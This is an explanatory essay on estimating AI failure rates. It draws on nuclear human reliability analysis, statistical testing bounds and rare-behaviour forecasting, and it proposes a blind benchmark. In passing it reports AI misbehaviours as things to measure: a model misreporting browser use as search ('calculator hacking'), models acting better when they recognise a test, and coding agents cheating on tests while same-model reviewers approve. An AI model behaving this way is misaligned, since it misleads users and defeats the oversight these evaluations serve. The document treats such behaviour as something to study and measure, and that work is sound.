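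A fuller test would give several teams the same AI system, evidence and broad question, and let each team build its own risk model or safety case. The organisers could then standardise the definition of harm, the scenarios and the structure of the argument one at a time, as the Ispra organisers did, and see how much each step reduced the disagreement.

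## Failure rates measured by testing AI systems

The comparison between AI systems and reactor crews has a weakness. The Halden researchers tested fourteen crews and the US study tested four, whereas a developer can put an AI model through a million conversations before releasing it. HRA analysts rely on judgement largely because they can't run enough trials, so a developer who can might count the failures instead.

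For some failures, developers can measure the failure rate by testing the AI system, which gives better numbers than the HRA methods do. How well this works depends on how rare the failure is and how closely the trials match real use.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no failures are seen, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

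| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 in 5 | Halden crews in the simple tube rupture |
| 520 | 1 in 170 | AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | The developer's claim |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | A claim a hundred times stricter |

If one of the trials fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. The system also has to fail much less often than claimed to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails 1 time in 20,000 easily meets the claim but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

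Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strongly a test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers favours one failure rate over another twice as high. The result favours a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by about 14 to 1, but favours 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

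A skilled attacker can provide more evidence than many fixed prompts. If a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failed attempt favours "safe" by 9 to 1. But someone has to estimate both rates, and if the team would break both kinds of model equally often, its failure to break a model is not evidence that the model is safe.

Developers also have to report how many trials they ran. A reported failure rate of 0% could mean no failures in 20 trials, none in 20,000, or a small rate rounded down. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that developers count different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 tries at each. Neither number can be used directly as *n*, the count of independent trials,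 in the 3/*n* formula.

### The limit for very rare failures

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago, because their usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait, on average, over a million years to see one failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

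In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about programs that have not yet failed. If all an observer knows is that a program has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about 50%. By the same reasoning, after 30,000 requests without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 30,000 is about 50%, and a service that receives a billion requests a day handles that many in about three seconds.

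Fixing each failure as it appears improves reliability less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the testers increased their total running time almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold because they had already found the faults that caused failures most often. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, and the testers need another long run without failures to rule that out.

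AI developers can run far more copies of a system than aircraft makers can, so they can measure lower failure rates. But the number of trials they need depends on what the claim covers. If a developer claims a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per request, 30,000 requests without a failure are enough. The same rate per year of use by all customers would require 30,000 years without a failure, because each trial is a year of traffic.

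### Adding prior confidence to the test results

A developer may have reasons to trust a system before testing it, such as the way engineers built it. Bayesian methods combine such prior beliefs with test results, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, which assessors can seldom justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. The calculation assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with that belief.

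Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/*n* bound, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as those drivers.

Now suppose the manufacturer is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The least favourable assumption is that, if the manufacturer is wrong, the car is only slightly worse than human drivers, since a long clean record would then be least surprising. With prior confidence *θ*, goal *ε* and required limit *p*, the confidence after *n* clean miles is approximately

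*θ* / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*) exp(−*n*(*p* − *ε*))].

This reaches 95% after 69 million miles. If the manufacturer's prior confidence is only 10%, it takes 476 million miles, more than the 3/*n* bound requires. No amount of testing would support a limit stricter than the goal, because the manufacturer stated no belief about lower rates. The method also requires much more testing once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, it required about 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 5 billion under a standard method.

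To accept the AI developer's claim of 1 in 10,000, an assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the true rate is below 1 in a million needs about 7,500 trials without a failure, while one who is 10% confident needs about 52,000. Two assessors with the same test results can therefore disagree about whether the developer has done enough testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the chance that software will run without failure in future, but the result still depends on the assessor's prior.

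Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence in a car could come from simple backup systems that engineers can check by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Without such systems, the 90% prior confidence is an expert's opinion. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also recommends surrounding AI with simpler safeguards.

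### Forecasting failures that tests haven't produced

Developers can also learn more from each test by measuring how close a model came to misbehaving, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have a small probability of answering it. Testers can estimate that probability by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

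Jones and colleagues took the ten requests in a test set that were most likely to produce the harmful answer and extended the trend to larger numbers of requests. Let *q* be the highest probability expected among *n* requests. Their method assumes that −ln *q* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, if *q* is 1 in a million among 100 requests and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000, −ln *q* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Reducing it by another third gives 6.1, so the worst of 10,000 requests should have about a 1 in 460 chance of producing the harmful answer. For 100,000 requests, the forecast is about 1 in 60.

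They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, which happens to match the share for Kirwan's analysts. The share rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. Some misses were very large, and the average error across the main tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

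Most of these results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked each for a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

Researchers have since found ways to estimate some rare failures more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that samples from a copy of the model altered to produce harmful answers more often. The researchers correct for this by giving each harmful answer less weight. An answer that the copy gives 100 times as often as the original counts as a hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given request. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

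In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered copy. They devote more samples to the model's partly written answers that seem likely to end in harm. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often each of 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources.

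These methods reduce the number of samples needed, but researchers still have to decide which failure to look for and which requests to use. Jones and colleagues assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests. They also checked their forecasts on sets at most a few thousand times larger than the test set, while a popular service may receive billions of requests a day.

### Tests that resemble real use

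The 3/*n* bound applies to real use only if the tests represent real use. Bloomfield and Rushby say that testers must choose trials at random from the situations the system will face, reproduce its environment and judge every result correctly. Future conditions must also be like past ones.

OpenAI researchers have made a serious attempt to meet these conditions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often they would occur after release. Once the model was released, the researchers used the same grader on real conversations with it to check the forecasts. OpenAI has started using the method before releases, according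 to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare the simulation with tests made from deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the tests 54%. Difficult prompts help find failures but are a poor guide to how often users will encounter them.

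For GPT-5.4, the researchers found that the simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates had barely changed. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated and real environments, which the team believes it can largely fix.

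A 21-fold error would not be unusual in an HRA study, but most of the forecasts were much more accurate. They also covered fairly common behaviour, whereas a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. If the failure depends on a tool that users of the older model never had, even a much larger sample of old conversations may not reveal it.

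### Repeated tries on the same task

A developer can ask an AI model the same question thousands of times, but the results may reveal little about how it answers other questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar versions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 86%.

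If every try had an independent 3% chance of failure, a model would get all 16 tries right about 61% of the time. The models did better because their failures clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

Clustering can make a safety test look much larger than it is. Suppose a developer asks 30 questions 1,000 times each and sees no failures. The 30,000 answers are good evidence about those 30 questions, but they count as closer to 30 trials when estimating failures on other questions. The model could still fail consistently on up to about 10% of those other questions.

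Small changes to a question can also affect the failure rate. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, the models failed 78 of 108 tries on one version but 11 of 324 on the other three. A tester who left out the difficult version would have measured a much lower failure rate. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so their results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, but they do show that a high average score can hide consistent failures.

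Testers often divide a dangerous task into stages and start the AI agent at each one, because it rarely gets through the whole task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) considered a task with four stages where the agent fails all ten tries at each. They asked how many tries the agent could have in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is at least 169 tries, counting each attempt at a stage as one try. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is 10.

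Both answers assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than it was in the test, whatever it has already tried or learned. The test results can't confirm this. An agent that remembers its mistakes or gets advice from a user may do better on later tries.

### Changes after the test

A developer can replace a model much faster than a power plant can replace its operators. Kelly and colleagues had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they had used to choose questions, because Google had retired it and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A failure rate for the old model would no longer have applied to the system answering those requests.

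Updates can make a system better or worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% on Kelly and colleagues' measure of consistency, up from 50% for Fable 5.1, but a misbehaviour called calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Misbehaviour rates also changed while the same model remained in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the typical category of misbehaviour varied more within one model's release period than between successive models, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this.

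The self-driving car example shows how much more testing an update can require. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the manufacturer is 99% confident that the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the new version must drive another 19 million miles without a death to meet the same standard. If that confidence is only 80%, it must drive 170 million, far more than the old version did. This is because the manufacturer's original 90% confidence applied only to the old version.

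AI developers can repeat an automated test of 30,000 requests far more cheaply than a car company can drive millions of miles, so for common failures the simplest solution is to test every version again. They can't collect new evidence for every version when it takes a year of real use to gather.

### Failures the grader misses

Few developers can have people read 30,000 conversations carefully, so they usually have another AI model grade them. If the grader catches a fraction *s* of the failures in *n* conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(*ns*). With 30,000 conversations, a grader that misses half the failures raises the bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. If the grader also wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, it produces about 30 false alarms, which people have to check before the developer can report that no failures were found.

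Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers that their grader had marked wrong, and it judged that only 3% of them might have been right. This suggests that the grader was seldom too strict, but the review didn't cover answers marked right, so it couldn't find failures that the grader had missed. A second model may also overlook the grader's errors, since language models often make the same mistakes.

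Williams and colleagues' comparison of forecasts with real use has a similar gap, because they used the same grader for both. If the grader missed some form of deception, the forecast and observed rates would both be too low, and the forecast could still look accurate. They note that graders often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and that this reasoning may reveal less about future models' intentions.

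### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often tell when they are being tested, just as reactor crews know when they are in a simulator. Williams and colleagues found that a model could identify almost all of the standard tests they examined and mistook few real conversations for tests. The model had much more difficulty telling their simulated conversations from real ones.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate may be lower than the rate in real use. Running more of the same tests won't correct this, because the same problem affects all of them. More realistic tests help, but the developer still has to judge whether the model has noticed any remaining differences between the tests and real use, and whether it would act on them.

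### Which failures developers can measure

Testing works best for failures that are fairly common and easy to recognise in a single answer. For other failures, testing can replace only part of the judgement.

| Failure | What testing can provide | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in ordinary conversations | A rate, often within a factor of two to five | Whether users, tools or the model will change |
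| A harmful answer to a known kind of request | An estimate, even for some rare answers | Which requests attackers will send |
| An agent completing a dangerous task | Success rates for separate stages | How the agent will retry, and who might help it |
| A model hiding its misbehaviour | Its behaviour in realistic tests | Whether it behaves the same when it sees no sign of a test |
| A catastrophe that people cause with AI | How much the model helps with some steps | Who would try, what would stop them, and which routes to harm are missing |

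Suppose tests show that a model gives usable help with a certain attack 1 time in 1,000. Experts' estimates of the chance that such help would lead to a catastrophe range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. The combined probability is then between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Another million tests could make the measured rate more precise, but they would not narrow the hundredfold range in the experts' estimates.

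## Using estimates that vary by a factor of ten or more

Nuclear regulators kept using HEPs even though they knew the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. According to the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, NRC staff rely on PRA when they review a plant's request to change its licence and when they judge how serious an incident or inspection finding was. They have to make those decisions anyway, and a PRA that left out operator errors would be worse. But in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, Xing and Chang (2018) counted about fifty HRA methods worldwide and acknowledged that differences between methods and between analysts could affect such decisions.

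### Decisions that tolerate a wide error

An analyst can often find out whether the HEP matters before trying to improve it. In the earlier broken-pipe example, the accident would damage the core only once in 100,000 years even if the crew always failed. If the limit is once in a million years, the HEP has to be below 0.1. An estimate of 0.001 would meet that limit even if the true value were ten times higher, but an estimate of 0.05 would not.

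A comparison between two designs can also be right when the individual estimates are wrong. If an analyst overestimates the HEP tenfold for both the old alarm panel and the new one, the ratio of the two estimates is still right. The errors don't cancel if the method suits one design better, as it might when its tables describe dials and the new panel is a touchscreen.

The evidence is mixed on whether these estimates can also be used safely to rank a plant's weak points. The teams in the ammonia exercise ranked the accidents similarly even though their frequency estimates differed hugely. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Methodological Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, got a very different result when they applied two methods to 26 operator actions at a Korean plant. They used IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's newest method, and K-HRA, Korea's standard method, which is based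 on THERP and ASEP. The HEPs differed by a factor of ten or more for 11 of the 26 actions.

| Operator action | K-HRA | IDHEAS-ECA |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another power supply within an hour | 0.047 (highest) | 0.0004 (second lowest) |
| Isolate a faulty steam generator before it overfills | 0.039 | 0.0004 |
| Start the alternative form of cooling | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Shut down the reactor from its switchgear | 0.0007 (second lowest) | 0.033 (joint highest) |

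Across all 26 actions, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.3, so the methods disagreed about which actions were most error-prone. Of the four actions that each method rated worst, only the alternative cooling was on both lists. A plant would therefore spend money on different improvements depending on which method it used. Nobody has measured how often crews fail at these actions, so the comparison can't show which ranking is better.

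### An estimate just under the limit

An HEP needs to be most accurate when it is used to show that a plant lies just under a limit. Suppose an AI safety case estimates a failure probability of 0.00003 against a limit of 0.0001, an apparent threefold margin. Suppose also that the estimate is the median of a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of ten either way.

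The standard deviation is then 1/1.645, or about 0.61 orders of magnitude. The limit is log₁₀(0.0001/0.00003), or about 0.52 orders of magnitude, above the median. That is 0.86 standard deviations, so the chance that the true value exceeds the limit is

1 − Φ(0.86) ≈ 20%.

The assumed error is fairly generous to the developer. With the wider scatter that fits Kirwan's results, the chance is about 29%.

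Asking more teams helps if their errors are independent. The next table covers the case where the geometric mean of the five teams' estimates is also 0.00003.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance that the true value exceeds 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| One team, no bias | 20% |
| Five teams, independent errors | 3% |
| Five teams, half of the error variance shared | 13% |
| One team, using a method that gives a third of the true value on average | 47% |
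| One team, using a method that gives a tenth of the true value on average | 78% |

The spread between the teams' estimates would not reveal a shared bias. If all five teams underestimated the probability threefold, the ratios between their estimates would stay the same. Teams in both simulator studies tended to underestimate error probabilities for the difficult events, so an AI developer should take seriously the possibility that all five estimates are too low.

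A single unbiased team would need an estimate of 0.00001 to reduce the chance of exceeding the limit to 5%. The developer could also add a safeguard that works differently from the others. If the limit applies to each request and testers can recognise the failure, 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would be better evidence than more analysis.

### Whether IDHEAS narrowed the spread

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for a proposal for either a single HRA method or guidance on when to use each method. The agency responded with the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), a family of methods. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) explains that one aim was to reduce variability between analysts and between methods.

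The NRC developed the first version, IDHEAS At-Power, with EPRI. The analyst draws a diagram of the tasks critical to the crew's response, then decides which of 15 failure modes could apply to each task. Each failure mode has a decision tree with questions about the conditions, and each path leads to a probability that experts estimated in advance.

Liao, Morrow and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method*, gave four teams two days of training and asked them to analyse five failure events. The teams had the same documents and could interview the same operator. They chose their paths without seeing the probabilities, so they couldn't pick paths to reach a number they expected. The researchers also analysed the events, as a fifth team.

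| Failure event | Highest HEP divided by lowest (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Plain tube rupture | 100 |
| Lost feedwater with a misleading flow reading | 10 |
| Restoring cooling to the pump seals after a fire | 10 |
| Stopping the pumps when their seals have no cooling | 10 |
| Lowering the reactor pressure after a small leak | 1,000 |

Liao and colleagues found no strong evidence of consistency between analysts. For the plain tube rupture, the method seems to have reduced consistency. The teams had stated what human error probability they expected from their own understanding of the event, and those figures were within a factor of ten of each other.

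In the US simulator study, two teams using the same older method usually differed by a factor of ten or less. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates tends to be about twice as large for five teams as for two, so a typical tenfold gap between two teams corresponds to a roughly hundredfold gap among five. By that standard, IDHEAS was about as consistent as the methods it was meant to improve on, though five events are too few for a precise comparison.

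The decision trees caused some of the disagreement. All five teams agreed on the main failure mode for the lost feedwater, but between them they chose three neighbouring paths in its tree, which made some HEPs ten times higher than others. The HEPs for stopping the pumps were fairly close even though the teams disagreed about the main failure mode.

The method did make disagreements easier to trace. Liao and colleagues could see which choice had led two teams to different results, and they used this to recommend clearer guidance. Most teams took about 38 hours to analyze each event, and the teams expected this to fall to between 16 and 24 hours with practice.

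The NRC now plans to use IDHEAS-ECA as its main tool for assessing incidents and inspection findings. This version estimates the chance that the crew runs out of time separately from the chance that it makes a mistake, such as misunderstanding the situation. The 2016 test did not cover it, but Chang reports that NRC analysts using it have had similar difficulties. Some conditions have ten levels of severity, and the analysts could not confidently choose the right one. The NRC is writing a more detailed guide to make their choices more consistent.

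In 2025 the NRC released *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, a database of the human error data behind the method, and, six months later, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA*. Better data may make the probabilities in the tables more accurate, but two analysts can still choose different ones. The Korean researchers concluded in 2026 that the results still depend on the analyst's experience and judgement.

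### Counting errors in simulators

The other main fix is to replace expert judgement with records of what crews do. Massaiu (2014), in *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators*, explains why earlier attempts failed. In the late 1980s, researchers recorded 1,600 opportunities for error in simulators and saw no significant deviations. By the 3/*n* rule, this shows only that the error rate was below about 1 in 530. Researchers also recorded too little about the conditions to tell whether a result from one plant applied to another.

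Two newer databases record the conditions in detail. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes how analysts can use them to calculate an HEP.

The NRC's database, SACADA, collects results from routine operator training. Plant staff divide each exercise into small tasks, such as identifying the ruptured steam generator, and record whether the crew succeeded. They also record the kind of thinking involved and conditions such as workload. To estimate an HEP, an analyst looks up the failure rates of tasks with similar conditions and combines them:

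HEP = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the failure probabilities of the critical tasks.

For each kind of thinking, SACADA allows between 60,000 and 3 million combinations of conditions, so few tasks match exactly. The analyst has to accept looser matches, using a statistical test or expert judgement to decide which conditions are similar enough. Judgement therefore still affects the result, although the analyst now has real failures to work from.

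For HuREX, the Korean database, experts review videos and logs of simulator exercises. Its records from one reactor design fill 45,000 rows, each describing one small task. An analyst can directly apply the resulting error rates only to control rooms with similar procedures and displays.

These records are already useful for estimating how much crews vary in speed. Suppose a crew has twice as long as the median crew needs. With the spread that Kim, Kim and colleagues took from HuREX, the chance of running out of time is about 2%. Chang reports that the slowest 5% of crews in EPRI's older experiments could take six times as long as the median crew, and with that spread the chance is 26%. That may be too high, because some of the slow crews had first made a mistake, and IDHEAS counts mistakes separately. Either way, an analyst who guesses the spread could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

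The databases can also show why crews fail. In one exercise that Chang describes, one crew out of fourteen didn't notice that a pump had stopped, a result compatible with any HEP from about 0.2% to 34%. But the wider SACADA records show that crews miss signals mostly when no procedure requires them to look, which helps an analyst decide which tasks should get a higher HEP.

Ujita (2024), in *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, argues that researchers should find out what causes the large differences in HRA results before building more data systems. The two kinds of work can support each other, but a larger database won't help if analysts disagree about which entries apply.

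### Keeping the variation in the estimate

Pooling simulator results can make an HEP look more certain than it is. Suppose crews fail 5 times in 500 attempts at one type of task. The pooled rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Now suppose the attempts came from ten scenarios with 50 attempts each, and all five failures happened in one scenario. The failure rate was 10% in that scenario and probably below 0.7% in the others, so the pooled interval doesn't describe either case.

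*A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2021) keeps these differences in the calculation. The model assumes that each scenario has its own HEP and that crews vary around it, and it estimates the size of both kinds of variation from the data. The resulting distribution of HEPs is wide if scenarios, plants or crews differ a lot, even when the total number of attempts is large.

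The model does not cover disagreement between analysts about how to rate the conditions. Greco and colleagues list this as a separate source of uncertainty, along with the limitations of HRA methods.

One calculation suggests how much those omissions could matter. In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) applied Bayesian statistics to a simplified version of IDHEAS-ECA, using invented data of roughly the same kind and amount as the NRC's. In three test cases, the 95th percentile of the HEP was only 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th percentile. They expect a ratio of 5 to 10 where data are sparse.

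Those ranges are much narrower than the tenfold to thousandfold gaps between the teams that tested IDHEAS At-Power. The calculation assumes that the analyst has chosen the right conditions, but the teams disagreed about which conditions to choose. An AI developer who calculates a range from test data alone would leave out the same kind of disagreement. The calculation is better suited to showing where more data would help most, which Radziszewski and Sakurahara also demonstrate.

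### Practices AI developers could adopt

Developers should define the failure event before anyone estimates its probability. In the ammonia exercise, agreeing on the length and use of one pipe reduced the disagreement from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6. *InSight-R* (2025) notes that choosing the failure events for a human reliability analysis still relies heavily on expert judgement, so an independent reviewer should check that the definition includes the harm people care about.

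Several teams should make estimates without seeing each other's. In SaferAI's malware workshop, discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but moved the two groups' estimates further apart.

The developer should publish every estimate with the reasons for it. An average would hide conflicts such as the one between the two ASEP teams, which gave similar HEPs for the pump seals but disagreed about the crews' training. A developer who can choose what to publish may also be tempted to show only the lowest estimate.

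Some of the failure events should be hard enough to produce failures. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned*, points out that seven failures in seven attempts are much stronger evidence than fourteen successes in fourteen. The seven failures imply a human error probability of at least 0.65 with 95% confidence. AI testers can create harder events by disabling a safeguard or giving an agent a task it can't complete honestly. They need easier events as well, because the teams in the US study disagreed most about the easiest one.

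Finally, developers should compare the estimates with later results, which is how OpenAI's researchers found their 21-fold error for calculator hacking.

### A blind benchmark for AI failure estimates

A benchmark could test these practices and show how accurate AI failure estimates are. It could follow the NRC's Halden study, in which separate groups made the predictions, ran the trials and compared the predictions with the results.

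The organisers would assign at least five teams to each of two methods, since the two or three teams per method in the US study were too few. Another group of experts would estimate the probabilities without a formal method. The organisers would also score a simple rule, such as assuming that a new model fails as often as the previous one. A formal method is worth using only if its estimates are more accurate than those from the experts and the simple rule.

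The teams would assess three systems, for example a chat assistant, a coding agent and a group of agents that share their work. The developers would have to keep the exact versions available until the trials ended. About twenty failure events would cover rates from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10,000.

| Example of a failure event | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| The coding agent cheats on a faulty test | Produces failures quickly |
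| The assistant answers a disguised harmful request | Depends on how teams imagine attackers |
| An agent cheats and a reviewer built on the same model approves it | Tests whether teams allow for dependence |
| The assistant misleads a user in about 1 of 10,000 ordinary conversations | Tests estimates of low probabilities |

In the first round, the teams would receive only a broad question, such as how often the coding agent will deceive its user, and would define the failure event themselves. In the second, the organisers would give every team the same definition, to see how much of the disagreement came from defining failure differently.

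For each event, a team would submit a best estimate, a 90% range and its main reasons. Teams would also have to say how they used language models. Hildebrandt warns that such models can produce plausible numbers that nobody has reviewed (*Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, 2026). Teams that relied on the same model might also agree only because they shared it.

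The testers would measure the failure rates only after that. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need 100,000 trials to see about ten failures, which would be enough to estimate the rate to within about a factor of two. People would have to check a sample of the automatic grader's decisions, including answers it had passed.

The organisers would score agreement and accuracy separately. Suppose the measured rate for an event is 0.02. Three teams using one method estimate 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002, while three using another estimate 0.005, 0.02 and 0.08. The first method's estimates agree more closely, differing by at most a factor of 2 compared with 16 for the second, but they are less accurate, with an average error of 1.2 orders of magnitude compared with 0.4.

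The organisers would also check whether each method's estimates tended to be too high or too low, how well they ranked the events, and how often the 90% ranges contained the measured rate. A well-calibrated team's ranges would contain it about 18 times out of 20. Assessors who hadn't seen the estimates would compare the teams' reasons with what happened in the trials.

### Costs and objections

At 38 hours per event, ten teams would need 7,600 hours to analyze twenty events, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. Having the teams define half the events themselves first would add to this. A smaller trial with five events would take less time, but it could mislead people about which method was better, because one unusual event would have a large effect on the scores.

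The benchmark also couldn't include the catastrophes that worry people most. Like the test questions for experts, it would identify poor estimators more reliably than good ones. A developer has no good reason to rely on a method for events that testers can't measure if it is often wrong by a factor of 100 for events they can.

AI systems change so quickly that the tested versions might be obsolete before the organisers publish the results. This matters less if the aim is to evaluate the teams and their methods, although a new kind of system could make their experience less relevant.

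The benchmark could also encourage rules that make teams agree without making them more accurate. Korea developed K-HRA partly to make analysts more consistent, and in the 2026 comparison it gave seven of the 26 actions the same HEP, 0.00941. IDHEAS-ECA's estimates for those seven ranged from 0.00054 to 0.033, a factor of about 60. If the actions differ that much, K-HRA produces agreement by assigning the same HEP to actions that should have different ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues add that a regulator who uses the same method as the plant's owner may provide a less independent review.

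Strict rules do have an advantage if someone measures the error they produce. If a method consistently gives a third of the measured rate, a reviewer can multiply its estimates by three. The reviewer can't correct a method this way if some of its users guess far too high and others far too low. Even for a consistent method, the benchmark would support the correction only for the kinds of failure it covered.
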